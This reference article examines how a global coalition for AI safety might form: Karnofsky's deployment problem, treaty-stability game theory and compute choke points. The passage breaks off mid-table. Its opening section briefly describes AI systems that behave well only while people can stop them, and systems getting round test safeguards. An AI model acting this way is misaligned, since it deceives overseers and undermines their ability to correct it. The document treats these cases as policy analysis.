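# Forming a global coalition for AI safety: members, mandate, precedents and powers

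## What the milestone is and what it is meant to achieve

A global coalition for AI safety would be a group of states, and perhaps companies, that agree to act together against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some AI strategists see its formation as a turning point, when those who take the dangers seriously have enough combined power to hold back those who do not.

The coalition's main concern would be frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models using a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Training produces a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model for far less than it cost to train. A careful developer's model can therefore end up with a careless developer if the weights are stolen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*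 (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that protecting weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Developers penalise bad behaviour in training, but a system may learn from the penalties to behave well only while people can still stop it. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of what the system would do with more power. In misuse, the system works as designed and a person directs it to harmful ends. The difference matters for a coalition because a misaligned system endangers its own maker along with everyone else. A government that understood this would have selfish reasons to be careful, which a government bent on misuse would lack. In September 2026 Finland's president raised such concerns in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*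 (2026), which describes capable AI systems getting round the safeguards on tests and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Competition discourages caution. Testing and security take time and money, and the developer who does them bears the whole burden while everybody shares the added safety. A rival who skips them can release sooner. States face the same pressure. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

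### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called the resulting predicament the "deployment problem". *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a company that has good reason to think it is about to build extraordinarily powerful AI. If it deploys the system hastily and the system is misaligned, the result could be a global disaster. If it waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Even if the company ends up with a system that is both powerful and safe, the danger remains, because other developers can still build unsafe ones. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

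Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI able to automate scientific research will arrive this century, that such systems could well acquire dangerous aims unless their makers take special care to prevent it, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given system had such aims. A sceptic could reject any of these premises. The last one matters a lot because, if the danger were easy to demonstrate, a careful company could show its rivals the evidence and most of them would stop out of self-interest, whereas the optimists would carry on if the evidence were ambiguous.

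Karnofsky sorts companies and governments into cautious actors, who take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. The hope is that at any given time the cautious actors together have the power to "contain" the incautious. This can mean stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe once deployed.

Careful developers also need to reduce the risk from other developers' systems, as a hypothetical example shows. If ten developers each run an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.5 per cent and the tenth changes nothing, the total falls to about 9 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the tenth. The nine cannot get the total below 5 per cent unless they also reduce the tenth's risk.

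Karnofsky does not think this means careful actors should give up building AI. If they did, incautious actors would probably end up with the stronger systems, and containment may require strong AI to find and patch security holes, watch for dangerous projects, or speed up research on alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended). Karnofsky finds the outlook nerve-wracking even if making a safe system takes only about 10 per cent more effort than making a dangerous one, because many developers might not make the extra effort.

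Karnofsky's later essay *We're not ready* is more sympathetic to stopping. In it, Karnofsky sees a more than 10 per cent risk that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive within a few years, and argues that adequate protections could not be ready in that time. Karnofsky would choose a worldwide pause if able to decide alone, but is less certain about a "partial pause". This matters for coalitions because one that leaves out important developers can deliver only a partial pause.

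### An agency with influence and no army

In *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) works through the deployment problem for an imaginary company, Magma. Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagines an International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name is modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty.

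The IAIA relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It has attracted excellent people, its recommendations are well argued, and governments commonly feel they should follow them by default. Formal provisions might help governments act faster. For example, the US Congress could authorise the president in advance to act on an IAIA recommendation.

Normally, IAIA tracks every major AI project, how close each one is to dangerous capability and what safety measures it takes. It presses developers through private discussion, public statements and endorsements that help a company recruit. It brokers deals between competitors who would both like to slow down. It shares safety techniques and evidence of danger, but withholds from incautious actors anything that would mainly help them build stronger systems. Once Magma has a system that is powerful and reliably aligned, IAIA can ask more of everyone else,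 for example that any system above a certain capability do as well on alignment tests as the best known methods allow.

The drastic circumstances arise when somebody seems about to deploy a system that could cause a global catastrophe and milder measures will not stop them. IAIA might then recommend that governments suppress AI development or deployment by any means necessary, up to cyberattack and a credible threat of military force. Karnofsky sees a risk that a government that hears the warning from the wrong people, or in the wrong way, may decide to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do.

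A coalition would fill a gap in this picture, which is that IAIA has no force of its own. It can take drastic measures only if governments with chips, cyber units or armies choose to act on its advice. Legitimacy works well on a company that cares about its reputation, but rather badly on a government that thinks the danger is overblown. Karnofsky also makes what he admits is a rosy assumption, that Magma and IAIA are both well-intentioned and see each other that way. A real coalition would have members who suspect one another of using safety as cover for commercial or military advantage.

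### Why a milestone and not an end

Katzke and Bullock argued in a 2024 essay that people working on AI governance should state their "theory of victory", a term from military strategy. A theory of victory combines an endgame with a believable account of how to reach it. They require an endgame to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible for hundreds or thousands of years, and to keep humanity's options open in the meantime. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course reading page from a training organisation, lists the essay's three candidates as moratorium, Leviathan and defensive acceleration.

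A moratorium is an indefinite worldwide ban on AI development beyond some threshold. It needs a coalition with close to universal reach. The "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, that enforces safety on everybody. Several states could set one up by agreement, or the first developer to build such a system could impose it alone. Defensive acceleration means developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones. It can begin without a coalition, but if states must also hold back harmful technologies, it faces the same coordination problem as a moratorium.

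By that standard, a coalition is not an endgame, because it lasts only as long as its members' governments want it to, and few alliances can be expected to last for centuries. It can, however, limit the danger while people work on something more durable. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes on these questions in a personal capacity, names three "security factors" in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a given development is, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The essay counts a global pause among the intermediate milestones a strategy might aim for. Carlsmith later discussed restraint at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A coalition chiefly supplies restraint. It can also pool evidence about risk, but it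 does not make any AI system safe, and the time it gains helps little if nobody uses it for safety research.

Not every AI safety strategy needs a global coalition. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine high-level views of how the world might safely navigate the arrival of powerful AI. They judge how feasible each vision is and how well it would guard against takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The visions range from private to government control, and from centralised to distributed development. Which looks best depends on disputed facts, such as how fast AI progresses and how much it changes the balance of power between states.

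Current proposals differ in how much they depend on a coalition. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). No country could achieve that alone while others continued development, so the plan depends on some kind of coalition. The crash programme that the US commission urged needs no coalition and would make one harder to form. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a bid for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. Cooperation works best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. The bid for advantage looks better when time is short or cooperation is unlikely, though it carries the most inherent risk. A moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least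 achievable of the three. This is a problem for supporters of a coalition, because the conditions that call for the strongest coalition also leave the least time to build it.

A coalition can also worsen two of the dangers that Delaney and colleagues weigh. A group of states strong enough to stop anyone's AI project has a great deal of power, and a state whose project it tries to stop may fight. Policies that serve one vision can also hurt another. For example, increasing the US lead over China looks less valuable to anyone who wants to preserve a balance of power. Better cybersecurity at AI developers helps in almost all of the visions, so it is a natural first project for states that agree on little else.

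### Four things that go by the same name

Much confusion comes from using "coalition" for arrangements with very different powers.

A joint declaration records that its signatories share a view. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a declaration helps identify who might join a stronger agreement, but it does not stop anyone from training a model.

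A technical network connects specialists, typically in government testing bodies, who compare methods and share results. It does part of the everyday work that Karnofsky assigns to IAIA. A good network could be the first to notice that a new model is dangerous, but it would depend on others with the authority to act on the warning.

A club gives its members benefits that outsiders do not get. Karnofsky suggests two versions: safe and powerful AI products might go only to states that let IAIA monitor their projects, and large compute providers might favour organisations that IAIA endorses. Excluding outsiders discourages free-riding, which means benefiting from others' safety efforts without contributing. It has the least influence on states with their own chips and models, which are also the states most able to build something dangerous.

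Members of an alliance that can enforce go further. They commit to act against a dangerous project, whether or not its owner ever joined, by cutting off supplies, imposing sanctions, sabotaging it or, as a last resort, using force. Only this kind of alliance could do what Karnofsky's drastic circumstances require. A single organisation may combine several of these forms, and a declaration may grow into an alliance, though this is not guaranteed.

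### How to tell that the milestone has passed

A signing ceremony is easy to observe and proves little. The test that follows is this reference's own, derived from Karnofsky's idea of containment. The milestone has passed when all four statements are true:

1. Members can detect dangerous AI development anywhere.
2. Members can stop it or delay it.
3. Members have agreed in advance what triggers action.
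4. No single exit would undo the arrangement.

The word "anywhere" is there because of the tenth developer in the example above. A coalition that can see only into its own members' laboratories would be monitoring only developers who have already agreed to be careful. Partial detection still has some value because it can give the coalition more time. Data centres large enough to train a frontier model are hard to hide, but if better algorithms let smaller installations do the same work, members will have to look in many more places.

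How much power a coalition needs to stop dangerous AI projects depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If safe AI systems can reliably defend against dangerous ones, the coalition can tolerate missing a few projects, and a delay of months may give defenders enough time to prepare. But Karnofsky raises the possibility that dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources. Members would then have to prevent nearly every dangerous deployment.

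The third statement is stricter than Karnofsky's own picture, in which IAIA is mostly a flexible body with no rule that a certain verified event must lead to a certain response. Flexibility has advantages, because a trigger written today may miss the danger that actually turns up, and developers can learn to stay just below a fixed limit. A single respected agency can perhaps work without triggers, but a group of governments probably needs them, because the evidence is likely to be ambiguous, each government will tend to think its own systems safer than others', and the time available may be the few months of Magma's lead. The agreement could still allow some flexibility by naming a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which joint action begins, and leaving the choice of action to a body whose authority members have already accepted.

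The last statement comes from the words "at any given time" in Karnofsky's hope. If containment depends on one country's chip exports or intelligence service, it lasts only until that country changes its policy, and the other members know this. This statement is likely to be the hardest of the four to satisfy, because the states that add most to a coalition's power are also the ones whose departure would do the most damage. It is also the easiest to stop satisfying, since an election in one member country could make a coalition fail a test it passed the year before.

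## Why states join, free-ride or leave

A coalition that depends on its largest members has to give them a reason to stay. Economists have studied such reasons mostly for pollution treaties, and they start from the premise that no court can make a sovereign state keep its word. A country that breaks a treaty can refuse to appear before the International Court of Justice. If it appears and loses, nobody can force it to accept the punishment. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do.

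### How large a group can hold together

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Barrett (1994) built two models of such agreements. In both, a treaty achieves little when many countries share a resource. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published an explanation of this approach with a worked case.

Each of N identical countries chooses how much pollution to abate. If country i abates q and the total is Q, its net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where w and c are positive numbers. Everyone benefits from the total, and each country pays for its own part at a cost that rises more and more steeply. A country that looks only after itself abates w/c. Under full cooperation each would abate N times as much. Now suppose that k countries sign a treaty and choose what is best for the signatories jointly, which is kw/c each, while the others carry on at w/c.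 The treaty is stable if it meets two conditions:

- A signatory in a group of k does at least as well as it would outside a group of k − 1.
- An outsider to a group of k does at least as well as it would inside a group of k + 1.

With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, each country gets a benefit of 3,800 if there is no treaty. If three sign, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth signatory would get 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets as an outsider, so the group stops at three. The treaty raises world benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12 per cent of the possible gain, since full cooperation would yield 200,000. Adding more countries does not help, because the stable group still has three members.

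In this model, when a signatory leaves, the rest punish it by abating less, since fewer of them now share the benefit. The threat is credible because abating less is in their own interest. But one departure from a large group barely changes how much abatement is best for those who remain, so the punishment is too small to deter anyone.

The stable group of three depends on the formula assumed for costs and benefits. The FAO lists other formulas under which the stable group ranges from no countries to all of them. But where many countries share the problem and many sign, the difference between cooperating and not cooperating is very small. A long list of signatories can therefore mean that the treaty requires little.

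### Twenty equal states

The effect of penalties is easier to see in a cruder example with invented numbers. Twenty equal states each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous activity. A state that holds back gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that holds back alone has a net loss of 2.5, so none does. Suppose also that a group holds back only if its members gain jointly. In a group of k members, each has a net gain of k − 3.5. A group of three would not hold back, because each member would lose 0.5, but a group of four would, because each would gain 0.5.

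The group also stops growing at four members. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three give up and the leaver's gain drops from 0.5 to 0. Outsiders gain 4 without restraining themselves, and one that joined as the fifth member would gain only 1.5. In any larger group, the others carry on when a member leaves, so the leaver saves 3.5, loses only the 1 that its own restraint brought it, and ends up 2.5 better off. Members therefore leave until four remain. Every government in the example can work out that each would gain 16.5 if all twenty took part, but each would still do better by leaving.

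A non-party measure, a penalty that members impose on states outside the agreement, changes the result. Suppose first that the penalty is fixed at 2.5 for every outsider. A member that leaves would then save 2.5 but lose the same amount to the penalty. If states stay when they are indifferent, full membership is stable, and a slightly higher penalty would give outsiders a positive reason to join.

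A fixed penalty requires someone who can impose it however small the group is. A more realistic assumption is that each member controls access only to its own market, so the penalty grows with membership. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.25 on every outsider.

| Members | A member gets | If it leaves: no penalty | If it leaves: fixed penalty of 2.5 | If it leaves: 0.25 from each remaining member |
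|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 (group gives up) | 0 (group gives up) | 0 (group gives up) |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 11 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 11 | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 19 | 16.5 | 14.25 |

In groups of 5 to 10, a state that leaves saves 2.5 and pays at most 2.25 in penalties, so these groups shrink back to four. A state leaving a group of 11 would face ten others and pay 2.5, which equals the saving, so members stay. An outsider facing 11 members pays 2.75 and does better to join. Each new member raises the penalty on the states still outside, so the group grows until it includes everyone. The same states under the same rules can end up in a group of four or twenty, depending on how many start together.

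This is the reasoning behind a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement binds nobody until enough states, or specified states, have ratified it. With the threshold at 11, the first ten states to ratify have made a commitment but do not have to act on it until an eleventh ratifies. Without the clause, they would be in a group that each of them wanted to leave. A threshold of 8 would do harm here, because the treaty would enter into force and then lose members.

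The clause cannot replace the penalty, however. Once a treaty without penalties is in force, a member still gains 2.5 by leaving. The drafters might provide that the whole treaty lapses if any member leaves, but this threat would be hard to believe, because if one of twenty left, the other nineteen would gain 15.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping. The clause also has drawbacks, since the treaty has no effect until the threshold is reached, and any state the clause names has a veto.

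All this assumes that members lose nothing by imposing penalties. If each member lost just 0.05 for every outsider it penalised, a group would need 13 members instead of 11 before everyone in it preferred to stay. Members would also be tempted to free-ride by leaving the penalising to others. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but worries that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett instead proposes separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, did restrict trade with outsiders, so such measures are at least possible.

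### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) tested penalties for non-members in a model that divides the world into 15 regions and uses data on their output, emissions and trade. Club members agree to a minimum price on carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent, and searched for coalitions that no set of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

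In Nordhaus's model, no region joins at any carbon price without a tariff. He also started it with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no such penalty. In every run, the coalition collapsed and each region did only what suited it.

At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 per cent or more get every region to join. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains, but with a 2 per cent tariff the membership keeps changing and averages about three regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff does not get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is then lower than under the $50 target, because most regions accept the penalty and stay out.

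If the carbon price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside when there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside when there is a 4 per cent tariff. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by levying the tariff on countries still outside, and the rest from the $15.6 billion loss it avoids by joining. In this model a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so the problem of penalties being costly to impose does not arise.

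That result depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation, and warns of a serious danger to the trading system. Some penalties also lack the advantage that tariffs offer the country imposing them. A country that refuses to sell chips, for example, loses the sales.

The failure at $100 is the more worrying result for AI. Joining costs more as the club demands more, but the penalty for staying out stays the same. Asking governments to forgo the most powerful AI systems is probably closer to the $100 target than to the $25 one, so a penalty that would get them to adopt shared testing standards might not get them to agree to a halt.

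One response is to ask less of some members. Iverson (2024) extends the club to two tiers. Countries in the second tier must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. First-tier countries do more because raising their own price also raises the price required of the second tier. In the model, the stable first tier consists of only the United States and the European Union, whose large markets let them achieve more than a bigger group without leverage. The world reaches a third of the efficient level of abatement, four and a half times what it would achieve without coordination.

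### Safety as a weakest link

Nordhaus notes that the model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which would raise different issues. For AI, these thresholds are the main issue. Carbon emissions add up, so a country that stays outside a climate treaty undermines only part of the treaty's effect. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish this "aggregate effort" pattern from two others. Some safety work is a "single best-shot" problem. For example, if one laboratory finds a reliable way to verify an AI system's behaviour, everybody can use it. Preventing catastrophe looks more like a "weakest link" problem, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, as a disease outbreak can.

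The result changes if only four of the twenty states in the example can build dangerous AI. Restraint still lowers the payoff of each of the four by 3.5, but every state now gains 20 if all four hold back and nothing if any of them does not. A coalition of just these four would secure the full gain, while a coalition of nineteen states would secure nothing if the missing state were one of the four. Including the states that can build dangerous AI therefore matters more than the number of members, although other states may still be useful for what they can supply or refuse to supply.

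Free-riding also disappears among the four. Unlike a state that leaves a climate treaty, which still benefits from everyone else's efforts, a state that leaves this agreement destroys the benefit for itself as well as the others, and drops from 16.5 to 0.

The remaining problem is trust. A state that holds back while another secretly carries on loses 3.5 without any benefit, so it should take part only if the chance that all the others comply is at least 3.5/20, or 17.5 per cent. If three others decide independently, the state needs about 56 per cent confidence in each. If all 20 states could build dangerous systems, each would need about 91 per cent confidence in each of the other 19. The coalition therefore becomes harder to hold together as the technology spreads, even if no state becomes less trustworthy.

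Real AI risk may lie between these patterns, especially if safe systems can defend against dangerous ones. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the risk of disaster depends on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's safety efforts. For plausible weights, the risk rises as the loser's efforts count for more, because losers tend to be laggards, who cut more corners, and because each side relies on the other's precautions. Free-riding therefore returns to the extent that safety depends on the sum of both sides' efforts.

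In the same model, a coalition could make the race more dangerous by publishing how advanced each country is. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested that openness makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and that openness makes everyone safer in less decisive races.

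### How beliefs about risk change the game

The weakest-link example leaves out what a state might gain by defecting. A state that breaks out of an AI agreement might hope to dominate the others, whereas quitting a climate treaty saves it some money. Many commentators conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

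*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows that whether it is worth building AI when your rival has paused depends on how dangerous you think AI is. If you pause too, you get 0. If you build, you gain W with probability 1 − p and suffer a disaster of size D with probability p. Building is therefore worthwhile only if p is below W/(W + D). This break-even point is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

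Above the break-even point, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side would still build if the other did but would rather pause if it could be sure the other would too. An agreement can then hold without penalties, provided each side can check on the other. The harm from losing the race does not affect the break-even point, since nobody loses to a rival who has paused.

The argument is weakest on the ratio of D to W. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader might expect rapid progress in AI to let them live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who values winning as highly as they fear disaster has a break-even point of 50 per cent.

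The post's argument also depends on both sides seeing the danger. Suppose the break-even point is 10 per cent, and one government puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The first would pause if the second did, but the second builds regardless, so the first builds too. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly find that international cooperation in their model becomes more stable when countries think the costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first. Their model assumes that the two countries share the same beliefs, but in practice a coalition would have to create that agreement. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*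 (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory. The results also depend on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

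Take evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale). The paper's formulas then give two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race, even if they expect the race to end badly.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, racing together and pausing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

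If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner still takes everything but uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Sharing the benefits of AI therefore makes a pause easier to agree on, as does greater doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

A state with a large lead cannot count on others to follow if it pauses. Suppose the leader would win about 95 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. With low uncertainty and a winner-takes-all prize, the leader pauses however low C is, but the laggard keeps racing unless C exceeds about 3.9.

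Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls and the international summits that began in 2023. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence that a government would give up a strategic lead. Their model also covers only two states making a single choice, and they expect that adding players would shrink the range in which a pause is rational.

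### Paying the laggard in technology

A leader that cannot frighten or punish a rival out of the race might pay it to stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes inducements such as a pooled research laboratory and a share of AI's benefits. But agreements to share benefits can be unstable. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that split a surplus of 300 equally. If a majority can decide the split, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a different pair can then overturn that deal. No division is stable if members can divide the surplus however they like.

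Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose offering states technology as an incentive. In their model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI. Research costs money, sometimes produces an advance and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any advance may be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and hurts the loser.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The pact ensures that the leader reaches the breakthrough first, gives the laggard useful technology it did not have to develop, and reduces accidents for both because only one of them is experimenting.

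Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between leader and laggard and on the value of ordinary AI advances. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind does not race, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If ordinary advances are worth more and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the pact holds only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect. In their numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race. At a gap of two, both sides keep the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears that the laggard will catch up.

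Higher stakes can help a pact hold. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

Sharing technology with a laggard can often persuade it to stop racing when cash would not. If the leader pays the laggard over time to stop, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal or breaks it early. A lump sum also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal.

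The pact can also survive poor monitoring. Stafford and Trager model a laggard that can do research in secret. It must pay for the research without openly using the results, and an accident would expose the cheating. If the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating is not worthwhile. In their model, a leader that can hide its discoveries can instead agree to share one at fixed intervals, because the laggard can easily see whether a delivery arrives. That version sometimes collapses through bad luck, when the leader makes no progress and has nothing left to share. Large-scale cheating would also require hiring and purchases that are hard to conceal.

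Stafford and Trager see the same bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states were close enough to building a bomb to make the offer worthwhile, but not so close that they refused it.

AI may not fit as well. In the model, if ordinary advances are valuable enough compared with the harm from accidents, no gap prevents a race. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, which suggests that ordinary advances are very valuable. It may also be hard to share harmless AI without sharing the dangerous kind, since even some safety research improves a system's capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

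The case for tolerating imperfect monitoring also assumes that a small secret project is unlikely to win the race and can cause only limited damage. If such a project could cause a global catastrophe, even a little cheating would be too dangerous to tolerate. Finally, the pact guarantees that the leader wins the race, and the model treats that as a success. But if the leader's system turned out to be misaligned, the leader would have used the pact to remove its competitors and then caused the disaster itself.

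### Keeping an agreement going

An agreement also has to survive changes in the technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing designs by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. If an agreement relies on verification and leaves members with the means to race, a member could break out suddenly, but it may gain less by defecting first, presumably because the others can restart just as fast. Dismantling everyone's data centres might be less stable if one state could rebuild sooner than the rest.

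Dividing the prize in advance also weakens the temptation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models deals between AI developers in which rushing ahead of a rival is worthwhile only if the prize reaches a certain value. Raising the follower's share from 10 to 40 per cent quadruples that value, and as the share approaches half, no prize is large enough to justify rushing. The small number of leading developers helps, since they can identify one another and notice violations, but they still have to negotiate and verify each deal.

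Agreements could also have time limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how growing compute affects restraint, notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other again. The paper does not model repeated renewals, and the argument is weaker in a race that might end, because a government that expects its next system to settle the contest has little reason to care about the next renewal. Short terms would therefore work best while the decisive systems still seem several renewals away.

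## Which states and companies have to be in

In the weakest-link example, only four of the twenty states could build dangerous AI, and a coalition that missed any one of them achieved nothing. One way to identify their real counterparts is to imagine the coalition without each candidate in turn and ask who could then train a frontier model unchecked. The coalition needs any candidate that could do so alone or give someone else the means. Other states matter less individually because they offer outsiders only a place to rent data centres or a route for smuggling chips.

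### Who trains the models and who owns the chips

Only the United States and China clearly qualify as developers. They account for nearly all the estimated compute behind the frontier models in the research group Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg, who charted the data up to August 2026.

On the American side, a few companies do most of this work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. A pact that covered only these five developers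 would probably leave more than half of the world's AI compute available to a newcomer, so the companies that own the chips have to be covered too.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The United States hosts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Other figures for China run from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by then,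 within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings China's share to 8 or 9 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. The 15 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because China discloses little.

The gap between individual sites can be even larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

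All these shares could change quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, the chips sold in the next nine months will have as much computing power as all the chips sold before them, so control over new chips will soon matter more than possession of old ones.

### The choke points

The supply of new AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three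 companies make that memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how quickly a cut-off would affect a developer who already has chips and wants more.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based | When a cut-off would bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | Within months |
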